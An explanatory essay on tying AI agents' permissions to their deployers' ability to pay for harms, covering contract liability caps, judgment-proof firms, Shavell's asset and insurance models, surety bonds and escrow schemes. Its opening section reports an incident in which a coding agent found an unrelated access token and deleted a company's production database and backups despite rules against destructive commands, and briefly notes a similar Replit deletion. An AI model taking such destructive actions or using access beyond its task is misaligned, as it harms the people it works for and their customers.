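# Tying AI agent permissions to the deployer's capacity to pay for harms

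## What stands behind an AI agent when it causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, paying money, changing records and running code. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do. The developer is the company that builds the model the agent runs on. When an agent harms someone else, the victim would naturally seek compensation from the deployer first, but a small firm can run an agent whose worst mistake would cost far more than the firm owns.

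One proposed answer is to tie the agent's permissions to the money available to pay for harm it causes. A permission is an action, or a class or size of action, that an agent may take without asking. Under such a rule, a deployer could let its agent move large sums or alter other people's records only if there were enough money to cover a mistake. This would be a financial responsibility requirement, a rule that allows an activity only if it is backed by a stated sum in assets, bonds or insurance. Compulsory car insurance is a familiar example. If only the party's own assets count towards the sum, the rule is an asset requirement. Alternatives include ordinary lawsuits and safety rules that apply regardless of wealth.

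### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent had a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion needed an access token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete production data. A single request deleted the database and the backups on the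 same volume in nine seconds.

The agent's written rules forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but its token allowed nearly everything. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, confirms that the token carried account-wide access, the broadest kind. It also confirms that a deletion request sent with the token took effect at once, although Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the written rules did not stop the agent, and its token lacked the limits that would have. Anyone who wants to cap an agent's actions by its deployer's wealth has to build the cap into the agent's access credentials, because a written instruction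 may have no effect.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving at their counters because three months of bookings and sign-ups were gone. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive said his team restored it within 30 minutes of reaching Crane, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

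PocketOS and its customers spent a weekend on emergency work, and Railway bore the cost of the recovery. Crane had contacted a lawyer, but neither his post nor Leib's report mentions any compensation. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement. Costs stayed small because Railway kept off-site disaster copies, which Crane evidently did not know he could count on. Without them, a number of rental businesses would have had losses to recover from PocketOS, a small software company that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists as the deployer.

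In a similar case from 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database, and the company's chief executive publicly promised the user a refund. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that the promise depended on his goodwill. A refund also returns only the price of the tool, which may be a tiny fraction of what the lost data was worth.

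### Who pays under present contracts

Developers' standard contracts leave most of the loss with the deployer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in late November 2026, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a human should review the model's output. They cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. They also exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and apply these limits to negligence as far as the law allows. A business that had paid $6,000 in fees over the year could therefore recover at most $6,000 from Anthropic, and quite possibly nothing for a wiped database. Anthropic promises to defend customers against third-party claims without that cap, but only if the claim concerns intellectual property.

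OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 sets the same twelve-month cap. The current version is dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from an archive of companies' terms, still reports the cap, though only in a machine-written summary. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the exceptions from the current text, which match the 2025 wording: gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the customer's duty to pay its fees, and each side's duty to indemnify the other.

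A contract binds only its parties, so a stranger harmed by an agent can still sue the developer directly. But the 2025 agreement requires the deployer to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims over applications the deployer has built. If the stranger wins, OpenAI can demand the full amount from the deployer, because the cap on liability has an exception for indemnities. In practice, OpenAI can collect only what the deployer has, so an indemnity from a firm that owns $200,000 is worth about $200,000.

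Toolmakers between the developer and the deployer also protect themselves. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a user who turns on automatic code execution assumes all the risks of running that code. The deployer's existing insurance may not cover the harm either. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, warns that cyber insurance usually presupposes an intruder, and an agent using its owner's valid credentials is not one.

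The contracts place liability on the deployer, often the party in the chain with the least money. Lawmakers could override this arrangement through extended liability, which makes a connected party, such as a developer, lender or parent company, liable for harm the injurer cannot pay for.

### Judgment-proof deployers

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award against it. This depends on the size of the claim as well as the party's resources. A company with $200,000 can pay for a $50,000 mistake but is judgment-proof against a $5 million one, and even a far larger company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. Company law makes the problem worse because shareholders normally lose no more than they put in, so the owners of a failed firm can keep their houses even when its victims go unpaid.

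Economists who study liability separate two choices that a deployer makes. Its care level is how much money or effort it puts into making harm less likely or smaller. For PocketOS, care would have meant using a narrower token, keeping a backup with a different host, or requiring a person to approve deletions. Its activity level is whether it engages in the risky activity at all and how much, such as whether it lets an agent work near live infrastructure and on how many jobs. A firm might supervise each agent well but run so many that the total risk is too high, or it might run a single agent and neglect it.

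Moral hazard is having less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. People usually mention it in connection with insurance, where the insurer bears the loss. An uninsured, judgment-proof firm is in much the same position, except that the victim bears the loss.

### How permissions are set today

Engineers consider none of this when they decide what an agent may do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces sixty years of methods for deciding which user or program may do what on a computer system. The classical question is whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object under given conditions. Role-based systems answer it by job function, so an accounts clerk can open the ledger but a receptionist cannot. Later systems add context or issue a token with a stated scope. Most of these methods follow the principle of least privilege,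 which is to grant only the access that the task needs. They base access on identity, role, task and circumstance but not on the user's solvency, so Railway would have issued the same account-wide token to a bank.

These methods are hard to apply to agents, Wei and Xiong argue, because an agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance the access it will need. A permission to send email also doesn't specify which emails the agent may send. Wei and Xiong propose defining an agent's authority by its effects instead: which data it may read and disclose, what it may change, and how much money it may spend. Their aim is security, but the proposal also suits a financial limit, because effects cause losses and spending is one of the effects they list. A rule that ties permissions to wealth would need permissions that are enforced, but they cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live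 servers offering tools to agents over the internet, about 41% of which required no authentication.

### Five forms of backing

Harm caused by an AI agent can be paid for in several ways, which differ in whose money is at risk and whether the payer can recover it from the deployer.

| Form of backing | Whose money pays the victim | Can the payer recover it from the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Own assets | The deployer's | The deployer is the payer |
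| Surety bond | The bond company's, at first | Yes, as far as the deployer can pay |
| Liability insurance | The insurer's, above any deductible | Normally no |
| Escrow | The depositor's, usually the deployer | Nothing to recover if the deployer made the deposit |
| Reserve | That of whoever set it aside, usually the deployer | Nothing to recover if the deployer set it aside |

A firm's own assets give it the most direct reason to be careful, because it pays any damages with its own money. But they are also the least reliable source of compensation for victims, since the firm can spend them, pledge them to a bank or distribute them to shareholders before anyone makes a claim.

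A surety bond is a promise by a third party, the bond company, to pay if the deployer does not. The company can then recover the money from the deployer, so for the deployer the bond works more like a loan, even though it looks like insurance to the victim. The company loses money only when the deployer cannot repay, so it has good reason to examine the deployer's finances closely before it signs.

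In liability insurance, an insurer charges a premium and pays the damages the insured owes to others. The insurer generally cannot recover this money from the insured, so insurance is the only form on the list that moves the loss off the deployer. For the same reason, it is the most open to moral hazard, unless the premium or the terms depend on how carefully the firm behaves. An insurer can absorb a loss that would bankrupt any one client because most clients have no loss that year. Correlated losses undermine this because they hit many clients at once through a shared cause, such as a faulty update to a model that thousands of firms use.

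Escrow is money held by a neutral party, or by a program, and released only when set conditions are met, so the deployer cannot quietly spend it. Hua and colleagues built a working version on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite). In their example, the provider of an email assistant promises that the assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The provider deposits 1 ETH, a unit of the cryptocurrency ether, and sets a payout of 0.1 ETH for each breach. A user who suspects a breach posts a small stake and files a challenge, and an independent verifier checks the log of the agent's actions. If the log shows a breach, or if the provider fails to produce the log within three days, the user collects the payout. Although the paper's title refers to insurance, the payout comes from the provider's own money and no insurer carries any risk.

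The same example shows the limits of such a scheme. Ten successful claims empty the deposit, and an eleventh isn't paid until the provider adds more money. The payout is 0.1 ETH no matter how much harm the stray email did. Only a registered party to the session can claim, so an outsider whose secrets the assistant leaked would get nothing.

A reserve is money set aside against losses. Its distinctive feature is that each risky action an agent takes can reduce it, even before anything goes wrong. For example, a deployer might have to count $50 against the reserve for each payment its agent makes to a new supplier, and the agent would stop when the reserve ran out. The same money can also be in escrow, since that term describes who holds the money rather than what counts against it.

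### Where a limit can attach

A financial limit can apply to the firm, to a defined role of the agent, or to each action. A firm-level rule might bar anyone from running an agent of any kind without $1 million in assets or insurance cover. A regulator can check this from a balance sheet or an insurance certificate, but the rule treats an agent that drafts newsletters the same as one that pays invoices.

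Setting the sum by role avoids that crudeness, since it can require little or nothing for drafting and a good deal for paying suppliers. Its weakness is that it assumes an agent will stay within its role. According to Wei and Xiong, role-based control relied on programs behaving as their roles prescribed, whereas an agent reinterprets its role each time it makes a plan. PocketOS's agent was assigned testing work in staging, so any sum set for that role would have been small, but the damage happened in production.

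A limit on each action applies wherever the agent operates. Hua and colleagues include such limits in their system, such as ceilings on any single payment and on the running total. But limiting each agent separately does not limit the firm as a whole. As Wei and Xiong observe, two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases, so all of a firm's agents have to draw on one shared account. Limits are also harder to apply to most other actions because, unlike payments, they have no stated amount. The request that deleted PocketOS's database included no amount, so somebody would have had to decide beforehand what a deletion might cost.

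### A worked example

To compare the rules, we can use a hypothetical firm with $200,000 in assets, no bond and no insurance. It gains $45,000 a year from an agent that could cost outsiders $5 million. The chance of that loss in any year is 1% if the firm takes no special precautions. It falls to 0.4% if the firm spends $15,000 a year on precautions such as narrower credentials and a person who approves deletions.

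Careful deployment is worth $10,000 a year to society, counting the firm's gain, the cost of care and the expected harm to outsiders, while careless deployment costs society $5,000 a year. The best outcome is therefore for the firm to run the agent and pay for care. A ban would lose the $10,000. But the firm can lose only $200,000 of the $5 million in harm, so it has little reason to spend the $15,000 on care.

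## The case for requiring assets or a bond

The argument for requiring assets or a bond starts from Shavell's model of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, set out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), Summers had already analysed why such firms take too little care. Shavell's model is fuller and also covers the choice to take up a risky activity.

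### How thin assets weaken liability

Call the harm h, the firm's assets y and its spending on care x. The probability of harm, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h.

A court cannot collect more than the firm owns. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for harm whether or not it was careless, the firm therefore minimises

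x + p(x)·min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the firm's assets and the harm. If the firm owns at least h, the two expressions are identical and its own interest leads it to the right choice. If it owns less, two things go wrong.

A firm whose assets y are less than the harm h it could cause takes too little care. Let p(x) be the probability of harm when the firm spends x on care. Society gains from more care until the last dollar spent cuts expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1. The firm stops when the last dollar cuts its expected payment by one dollar, or −p′(x)y = 1. Because y is smaller than h, the firm spends less on care than is best for society, and the gap grows as its assets shrink.

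The firm also engages in the activity too readily. It compares its gain, g, with x + p(x)y, although the true cost is x + p(x)h. If g lies between the two, the activity makes money for the firm but leaves society worse off. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

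The hypothetical firm with $200,000 in assets and a possible $5 million loss shows both failures. Its expected liability without care is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000 a year, and care would reduce that to 0.4%, or $800. Because care would cost $15,000 and save the firm only $1,200, the firm takes none. It would also run the agent for any gain above $2,000 a year, although the expected harm to outsiders is $50,000.

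The saving grows with the firm's assets and reaches $15,000 at $2.5 million. From that point on, the saving covers the cost of care, even though a firm with $2.5 million could pay for only half of the loss.

Negligence rules reduce the problem. A firm that takes due care owes nothing under negligence, so care removes its whole expected liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes the firm less likely to have to pay. In the example, this makes care worth 1% of the firm's assets instead of 0.6%. The firm with $200,000 in assets still would not take care, since spending $15,000 would reduce its expected liability by only $2,000, but firms with more than $1.5 million would.

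| Assets at stake | Saving from care, strict liability | Saving from care, negligence | Does $15,000 of care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 | Under neither rule |
| $1.5 million | $9,000 | $15,000 | Only under negligence, and only just |
| $2.5 million | $15,000 | $25,000 | Under both, just barely under strict liability |
| $5 million | $30,000 | $50,000 | Under both |

Having few assets also distorts a firm's activity less under negligence, but mainly because negligence does little to restrain activity however wealthy the firm is. A careful firm doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes. If the agent brought in only $30,000 a year, a careful firm would keep $15,000 after paying for care and would continue to run the agent, while outsiders bore $20,000 in expected harm.

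Negligence's advantage in encouraging care also depends on how courts assess damages. *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2008) shows that negligence can do worse than strict liability when the court asks whether the carelessness caused the loss. In the example, a careless firm would then be liable only for the 0.6 percentage points of risk that care would have removed, and the point at which care pays would rise back to $2.5 million.

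### Barring firms that own too little

If poor firms are careless and take on too much risk, a regulator could bar them from the risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed such a rule, assuming that the regulator can see what each party owns but not how much care it takes or how much it gains from the activity. A regulator that could see care could demand it directly and would have less use for an asset test.

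In this model, an asset requirement works only by removing firms whose assets fall below the required level. The remaining firms take exactly as much care as they did before.

Some of them should be excluded. A firm that owns $200,000 and runs the example agent carelessly causes $50,000 a year in expected harm. If it gains between $2,000 and $50,000 a year, it would go ahead even though the harm exceeds the gain, and the rule rightly stops it. But the rule also stops a careless firm that gains $60,000, which would leave society $10,000 better off. The gain need not be money. A small charity with almost nothing in the bank might do a great deal of good with an agent that helps people claim benefits.

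Shavell raised this objection in 1986 with the example of a chemical plant. The plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected loss is about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay about $100,000 to run the plant ought to be allowed to. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some of those people, including some who might have taken fairly good care.

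Whether any requirement is worth having depends on the poorest firms. A firm with no assets has nothing to lose, so it takes no care and goes ahead however small its gain. Barring such firms helps only if their average gain is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care:

E(g) < p(0)h.

In the example, p(0)h is $50,000. Some asset requirement will improve matters if deployers gain $45,000 on average, but none will if they gain $60,000. Richer firms are more careful and more selective about which activities they take on, so if excluding the poorest firms does not improve matters, excluding richer ones will not either. The test assumes that poor firms gain as much from the activity as rich ones do.

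Shavell proves that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm, which is $5 million in this example. Suppose the regulator cuts the requirement from $5 million to $4.9 million. The newly admitted firms have almost the whole harm at stake, so they take care, and they run the agent if they gain more than $34,600 a year. Society benefits only if the gain exceeds $35,000. At worst, the change admits a firm that costs society $400 a year. It also admits every firm with assets in that range and a larger gain, and one that gains $45,000 adds $10,000 a year. The case for further cuts weakens as the requirement falls, and in this example it weakens abruptly at $2.5 million, where firms stop taking care.

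These results concern incentives. A legislator who mainly wants victims to be paid would want the full $5 million behind every agent, and would have to accept shutting out a larger number of useful firms. Shavell suspects that compensation is the main reason such requirements exist, but he doubts that it is the best one, because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. He cites a 2002 survey of the American tort system, which found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

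The case for a requirement also depends on who the victims are. When a firm harms only its own customers, Shavell finds that financial requirements tend to do more harm than good. Customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous service, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer. The car rental businesses that lost their bookings were PocketOS's customers, so in principle they could have asked about backups before they signed up, though it is unclear how many would have known to ask. The case is stronger for agents that can hurt strangers, who have no contract with the firm and no chance to refuse the risk.

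### When firms can raise the money

In Shavell's main model, a firm's assets are fixed, so a firm with less than the required amount cannot take part in the activity. Real firms can raise money from investors. He expects this to increase the best requirement, because more of the useful firms would meet it instead of leaving. If raising capital cost nothing, the regulator could require assets equal to the full harm, and every firm would comply and then take proper care. Because raising capital does cost something, the best requirement would still tend to be lower than the harm.

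If owners can add money to the firm, an asset requirement can also lead them to take more care. Shavell contrasts his own model with Pitchford's 1995 model, in which the requirement helps only because owners put more of their own money into the firm and then have more reason to protect it. A loan would not have the same effect. If the $200,000 firm borrows $2.3 million to pass the test and then loses everything, the lender bears most of the loss and the owners lose the same $200,000 as before.

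Suppose instead that the owners supply the $2.3 million themselves, which brings the firm's assets to $2.5 million and gives it reason to take care. The firm pays $15,000 for care and $10,000 in expected liability out of its $45,000 gain, which leaves $20,000. The owners will agree to this only if tying up the money costs them less than $20,000 a year, or about 0.9% of the sum. Society benefits only if that cost is below $10,000, because outsiders bear another $10,000 in expected harm that the firm can't pay for. If the cost is between $10,000 and $20,000, the firm will comply with the rule and run the agent at a net loss to society.

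Even 0.9% a year is a low return on money that an investor might lose, so many firms of this kind would probably drop out. Large deployers could meet the requirement more easily if the rule sets one sum per firm, because a company with ten such agents would spread the cost over ten times the gain.

### When care eats into assets or shrinks the harm

Shavell treats care as effort, such as paying attention, which does not reduce the money available for damages. But much of the care a deployer can take costs money. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that, in this case, a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take either too much care or too little.

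Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why a firm with few assets may spend too much on care. If the firm expects to lose everything in an accident, each dollar it spends on care leaves it one dollar less to lose. With accident probability p, a dollar of care therefore costs the firm only 1 − p dollars, and its potential victims in effect subsidise the rest. The firm overspends if this subsidy outweighs the weaker incentive from having few assets.

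The subsidy is tiny for rare disasters. At a 1% risk, a dollar of care costs the firm 99 cents, and the point at which care becomes worthwhile in the example falls from $2.5 million to $2.49 million. The effect would matter only for a firm that was quite likely to cause a loss it could not pay, and such a firm would not stay in business long. Beard's result is correct, but it gives little reason to trust deployers who have few assets with dangerous permissions.

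Miceli and Segerson also include the cost of going to court, which further weakens the smallest firms' incentive to be careful. If a trial would cost the two sides a total of $250,000, nobody gains by suing a firm that owns $200,000. That firm's expected liability is zero, so it loses even the $1,200 incentive.

*Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) poses a more serious challenge to Shavell's results. Shavell assumes that care makes an accident less likely, while Kim and Koh assume that it reduces the size of the accident without changing its probability. For an AI agent, a backup with a separate host is this kind of care, since it doesn't prevent a deletion but greatly reduces the resulting harm.

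Suppose the risk is fixed at 1% a year, and spending $15,000 on backups reduces the harm from $5 million to $2 million. A firm that owns $2 million could pay for the smaller loss in full. With backups, its expected cost is $15,000 plus 1% of $2 million, or $35,000. Without them, its expected cost is 1% of everything it owns, or $20,000. It does not buy backups, because a firm that would be wiped out either way saves nothing by reducing the harm.

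Taking care is worthwhile for a firm only if its assets are at least h(x*) + x*/p, where x* is the best level of care, measured by its cost, h(x*) is the harm that remains with that care, and p is the probability of harm. In this example, the threshold is $2 million plus $1.5 million, or $3.5 million. Firms with fewer assets take no care at all, whereas in Shavell's model firms take gradually less care as their assets fall.

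This reverses Shavell's conclusion that a regulator can admit firms with assets just below the full harm because they behave almost perfectly. In Kim and Koh's model, firms just below the line behave as badly as the poorest. The best requirement can therefore exceed the harm a careful firm would cause, and if carelessness is damaging enough, the regulator should ban every firm that would not take care. In the example, banning all firms with less than $3.5 million is best if the firms that gain at least $35,000 a year gain less than $50,000 on average.

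*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies this literature to the most advanced AI systems, notes that theory gives conflicting advice depending on whether the injurer has more control over the probability or the size of an accident. Agent deployers control both, since narrow credentials and human approval make a bad action less likely, while backups and payment ceilings limit the damage. For each permission, a regulator would have to judge whether preventing accidents or limiting their damage matters more before it could tell whether requiring a sum below the expected loss is sensible or reckless.

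### Cash deposits and surety bonds

A deposit or a bond stays in place even if the owners move the firm's other money. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) describes how American regulators already require this kind of backing from landfills, mines, oil tankers and nuclear power stations. Firms can set up a trust fund or an escrow account, or buy a surety bond, a bank's letter of credit or an insurance policy. Most programmes also let wealthy, stable firms meet the requirement with their own assets and credit rating.

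A cash deposit from the owners' money gives the firm the clearest incentive to take care. If the agent causes a loss, the owners lose the deposit, so $2.5 million in escrow encourages the same care as $2.5 million in assets. The drawback is the cost. Tawil (2003), in *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands*, a Congressional Budget Office paper on mining and drilling, defines this cost as the difference between the interest a firm pays to borrow the money and the interest it earns on it in escrow. If the example firm borrowed at 9% and earned 4%, a $2.3 million deposit would cost it $115,000 a year, far more than the $45,000 the agent brings in.

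Surety bonds are much cheaper. Tawil reports that in the 1980s and 1990s, bonds guaranteeing that mining and drilling companies would restore the land cost between 0.37% and 3.5% of their face value per year. A surety company can charge less than an ordinary lender because it specialises in judging the risk that the operator will default.

The surety's right to recover its payout is worth little against a firm with few assets. Suppose the $200,000 firm obtains a $2.5 million bond and its agent causes the $5 million loss. The surety pays $2.5 million, recovers $200,000 and loses $2.3 million. The firm loses no more than it would have without the bond, so the bond alone gives it no new reason to be careful.

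The bond gives the firm a new incentive to take care only if its price depends on how careful the firm is. The surety's expected loss is $23,000 a year if the firm is careless and $9,200 if it is careful, or 0.92% and 0.37% of the bond's face value. If the surety prices the bond to match, care saves the firm $13,800 in fees and $1,200 in expected liability. The total, $15,000, is what care would save the firm if it had $2.5 million of its own at stake. If the surety cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, the firm pays $23,000 for the bond, skips the precautions and still clears $20,000 a year after expected liability. Victims would recover more than without the bond, but the harm would be just as likely.

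Bonds therefore admit some useful firms that could not afford a deposit, but they make safety depend on what the surety can observe. Boyd counts the surety's scrutiny among the main benefits of bonding rules, because a surety with its own money at risk watches the firm's finances and risks more closely than a regulator might. Liability insurance, which most such requirements also accept, similarly depends on the insurer's ability to observe how much care the firm takes.

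Sureties can also refuse to sell bonds. Tawil reports that the supply of mining bonds shrank after surety companies lost heavily, mostly on construction and financial guarantee bonds. Claims rose from 20% of premiums in 1999 to 82.5% in 2001. The companies withdrew first from their riskiest lines, which included land restoration because the obligations last many years and are hard to predict. Mining bonds made up only about 1% of the surety business. Bonds for AI agents would also start as a small line with an uncertain record of claims. If sureties stopped writing them, a bond requirement would shut out every deployer that couldn't put up cash instead.

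### Proposals to bond AI agents

Several papers from 2026 propose bonds or stakes for AI agents, though most of these designs are not yet in commercial use. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) comes closest to a conventional requirement. It covers agents that log in to a user's account on a platform and act for the user. Under its scheme, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated. The platform, a government body or an independent auditor might run the certification, and providers of high-risk agents might first have to carry insurance or post a bond. Zhang and Xu name no sum, and they warn that certification can become an entry barrier if it is too strict.

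In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents post their own cryptocurrency as collateral, with higher stakes for agents that have a poor record. Unlike a flat asset requirement, this ties the amount to observed risk. The people who create or run agents would bear the liability at first, and insurance and stakes would gradually take over.

Xu also suggests that an agent without money could stake its reputation score. Losing the score might deter misconduct, but it would not compensate anyone. The "compute bonds" in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) have much the same problem. The paper sets spending ceilings for agents based on how robust they prove in audits. An agent that broke its contract or dropped to a lower tier would forfeit processor time or credits for running AI models. The paper presents these bonds as one possible way to enforce the ceilings and leaves the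 details for later work.

*AgentCity* (2026) calculates that an agent's operator would lock up about $376,000 for a high-risk task in a mission worth $100,000. The stake exceeds the mission's value because the paper assumes that the penalty takes effect only about 80% of the time and costs the operator a third of the stake, which makes the expected penalty roughly $100,000. Honest operators get the whole stake back and lose only what the money could have earned elsewhere. The paper concludes that only operators with cheap or idle capital could rationally take on such work.

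The cost depends on how long the money is locked up. At 10% a year, locking up $376,000 costs about $310 for three days but nearly $38,000 for a full year. A bond that covers a single short task is far cheaper than a standing deposit, if the operator can raise the money. But *AgentCity* bases the stake on the mission's value, and an agent on a $100,000 job may be able to do $5 million of damage to third parties.

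Other designs mostly protect the agent's customers. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding the customer's fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. If the job involves moving the customer's money, the provider posts collateral before receiving the funds, and the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter. The paper compares this to the performance bonds that building contractors post. Hua and colleagues also require the provider to deposit collateral before anyone uses the agent. Shavell thought a mandatory requirement was least necessary for protecting customers, since they can refuse to deal with a provider that offers no deposit.

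*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) addresses a kind of harm closer to the PocketOS accident. It proposes a scheme that attaches collateral to a particular action and uses it to pay for the limited loss that remains after attempts at recovery. In tests on a database system, the scheme substantially reduced uncompensated harm. It also ran on a public test version of a blockchain. The scheme covers only losses with a known upper limit, and the paper leaves open whether an insurer could back the bond.

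*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that the deployer post a bond and lose money from it when an authorised agent causes verified harm. To persuade deployers to join, the scheme caps their liability at the value of the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, but sets no cap if the agent exceeds them.

The cap could bring back the problem the bond is meant to solve. In the worked example under strict liability, a firm with $5 million in assets takes care because care saves it $30,000 a year. If it posted a $1 million bond and owed nothing beyond that, care would save it only $6,000, less than the $15,000 care costs, so it would stop taking care unless the authorised limits required the precautions. Unlimited liability outside those limits helps little if the deployer is poor, because a firm with $200,000 cannot lose more than that.

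## The case for compulsory insurance

Liability insurance for an agent costs a firm less than a cash deposit, and most financial responsibility rules let the firm use it to make up a shortfall in its assets. Advocates of compulsory insurance argue that it can also make firms more careful, which an asset requirement does not do in Shavell's main model. But they expect that judgment-proof firms won't buy enough insurance unless the law requires them to.

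### Why voluntary cover falls short

A judgment-proof firm gets little benefit from its insurance premium. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 in harm. Without insurance, the person's expected loss is 10% of $10,000, or $1,000. A policy that pays the first $1,000 of a claim has a fair premium of $100, which equals the insurer's expected payout. If the harm happens, the victim collects $1,000 from the insurer and the court still takes the person's remaining $9,900. The expected cost with the policy is therefore $100 plus 10% of $9,900, or $1,090. The person has spent $100 to reduce an expected loss by $10, and the other $90 covers harm that the victim would otherwise have borne.

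Insurance would be an even worse bargain for the hypothetical firm with $200,000 in assets. If it runs its agent carelessly and without insurance, its expected liability is $2,000 a year. Enough cover to pay for the whole $5 million loss would cost about $48,000 a year at a fair price.

Shavell assumes that people care only about their average outcome. He accepts that an owner who fears losing the business might buy some cover voluntarily. But a firm that buys only because the law requires it will buy the minimum, since each extra dollar of cover costs the firm more than it expects to gain. A regulator therefore can't set a low minimum and expect prudent firms to buy more.

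### If insurers can see care

Under the rule that Shavell studies, a firm's assets and insurance cover must together reach a required sum, z. If the firm has assets y and pays a premium π for cover c, it must satisfy

y − π + c ≥ z.

An insurer that can see how much the firm spends on care, x, can set the premium at π = p(x)c, where p(x) is the probability of harm. The premium then falls as the firm becomes more careful. If harm happens, the firm also loses whatever it has left, y − π. Its total expected cost is

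x + p(x)c + p(x)(y − π) = x + p(x)z,

as long as the firm buys the minimum cover and z is no more than the harm. The firm therefore behaves as if it had z of its own money at stake, however little it owns. If z equals the full harm, the firm's own interest leads it to the level of care that is best for society.

Suppose the law requires $5 million of combined backing in the worked example. If the firm takes care, it needs about $4.82 million of cover, which costs about $19,300. It also has a 0.4% chance of losing its remaining $180,700, an expected loss of about $700. These come to $20,000, and taking care costs another $15,000, for a total of $35,000. Without care, the premium and the expected loss come to $50,000. The firm saves $30,000 by spending $15,000, so it takes care. It keeps $10,000 of its $45,000 gain, which is what careful deployment is worth to society.

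A $2.5 million requirement would be just enough to make taking care financially worthwhile for a firm, but it would encourage too much activity. A careful firm would bear only $25,000 of the $35,000 total cost, so it would run agents that bring in too little to justify the risk.

Shavell proves that if insurers can observe how much care firms take, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement. He replaces the asset requirement with an insurance requirement whose premium equals the assets that were required. In the example, a firm with $20,000 can just afford full cover at the premium charged to careful firms, leaving aside what it spends on care. An asset requirement of $20,000 and an insurance requirement of $5 million would therefore admit the same firms. A firm with $200,000 would be careless under the asset requirement, but under the insurance requirement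 it would take care, or stay out if its gain were too small to cover the full cost. If the best asset requirement were higher than $20,000, the insurance requirement would also admit useful firms that the asset requirement shuts out.

Requiring full cover isn't always best, because some useful parties, such as a small charity, can't afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for businesses, which can borrow against future profits. He therefore favours full compulsory cover for firms that endanger strangers, provided that insurers can observe how much care those firms take.

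He also assumes that insurers charge a fair price and have no administrative costs. A real insurer has to cover its expenses and will want to charge extra for a risk it doesn't understand. For the careful firm in the example, the agent is worth running only if the premium is below about $29,000, or roughly 0.6% of the firm's cover. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit. Errors-and-omissions insurance for technology companies, which covers faulty work, costs between 0.3% and 3%. At 3%, the firm would pay more than $140,000 a year to insure an agent that brings in $45,000.

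Insurers may also refuse to sell cover. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers are pulling back from AI. If a small deployer can't find a seller, compulsory insurance in effect bans it from deploying. A rival with $5 million in assets could carry on without a policy.

### If insurers cannot see care

An insurer that can't observe how much care firms take has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium. Insurance then weakens their incentive to take care.

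Ordinary moral hazard arises when people take less care because insurance would pay part of what they owe. Shavell describes a person with $200,000 who could owe $100,000 after an accident. With $80,000 of cover, this person would pay only $20,000 and so has less reason to prevent the accident. Premium-related moral hazard affects people whom an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance. If the same person could owe $1 million, they would lose everything even with $500,000 of cover. But if they have already paid a $30,000 premium, they have only $170,000 left to lose and so less reason to be careful.

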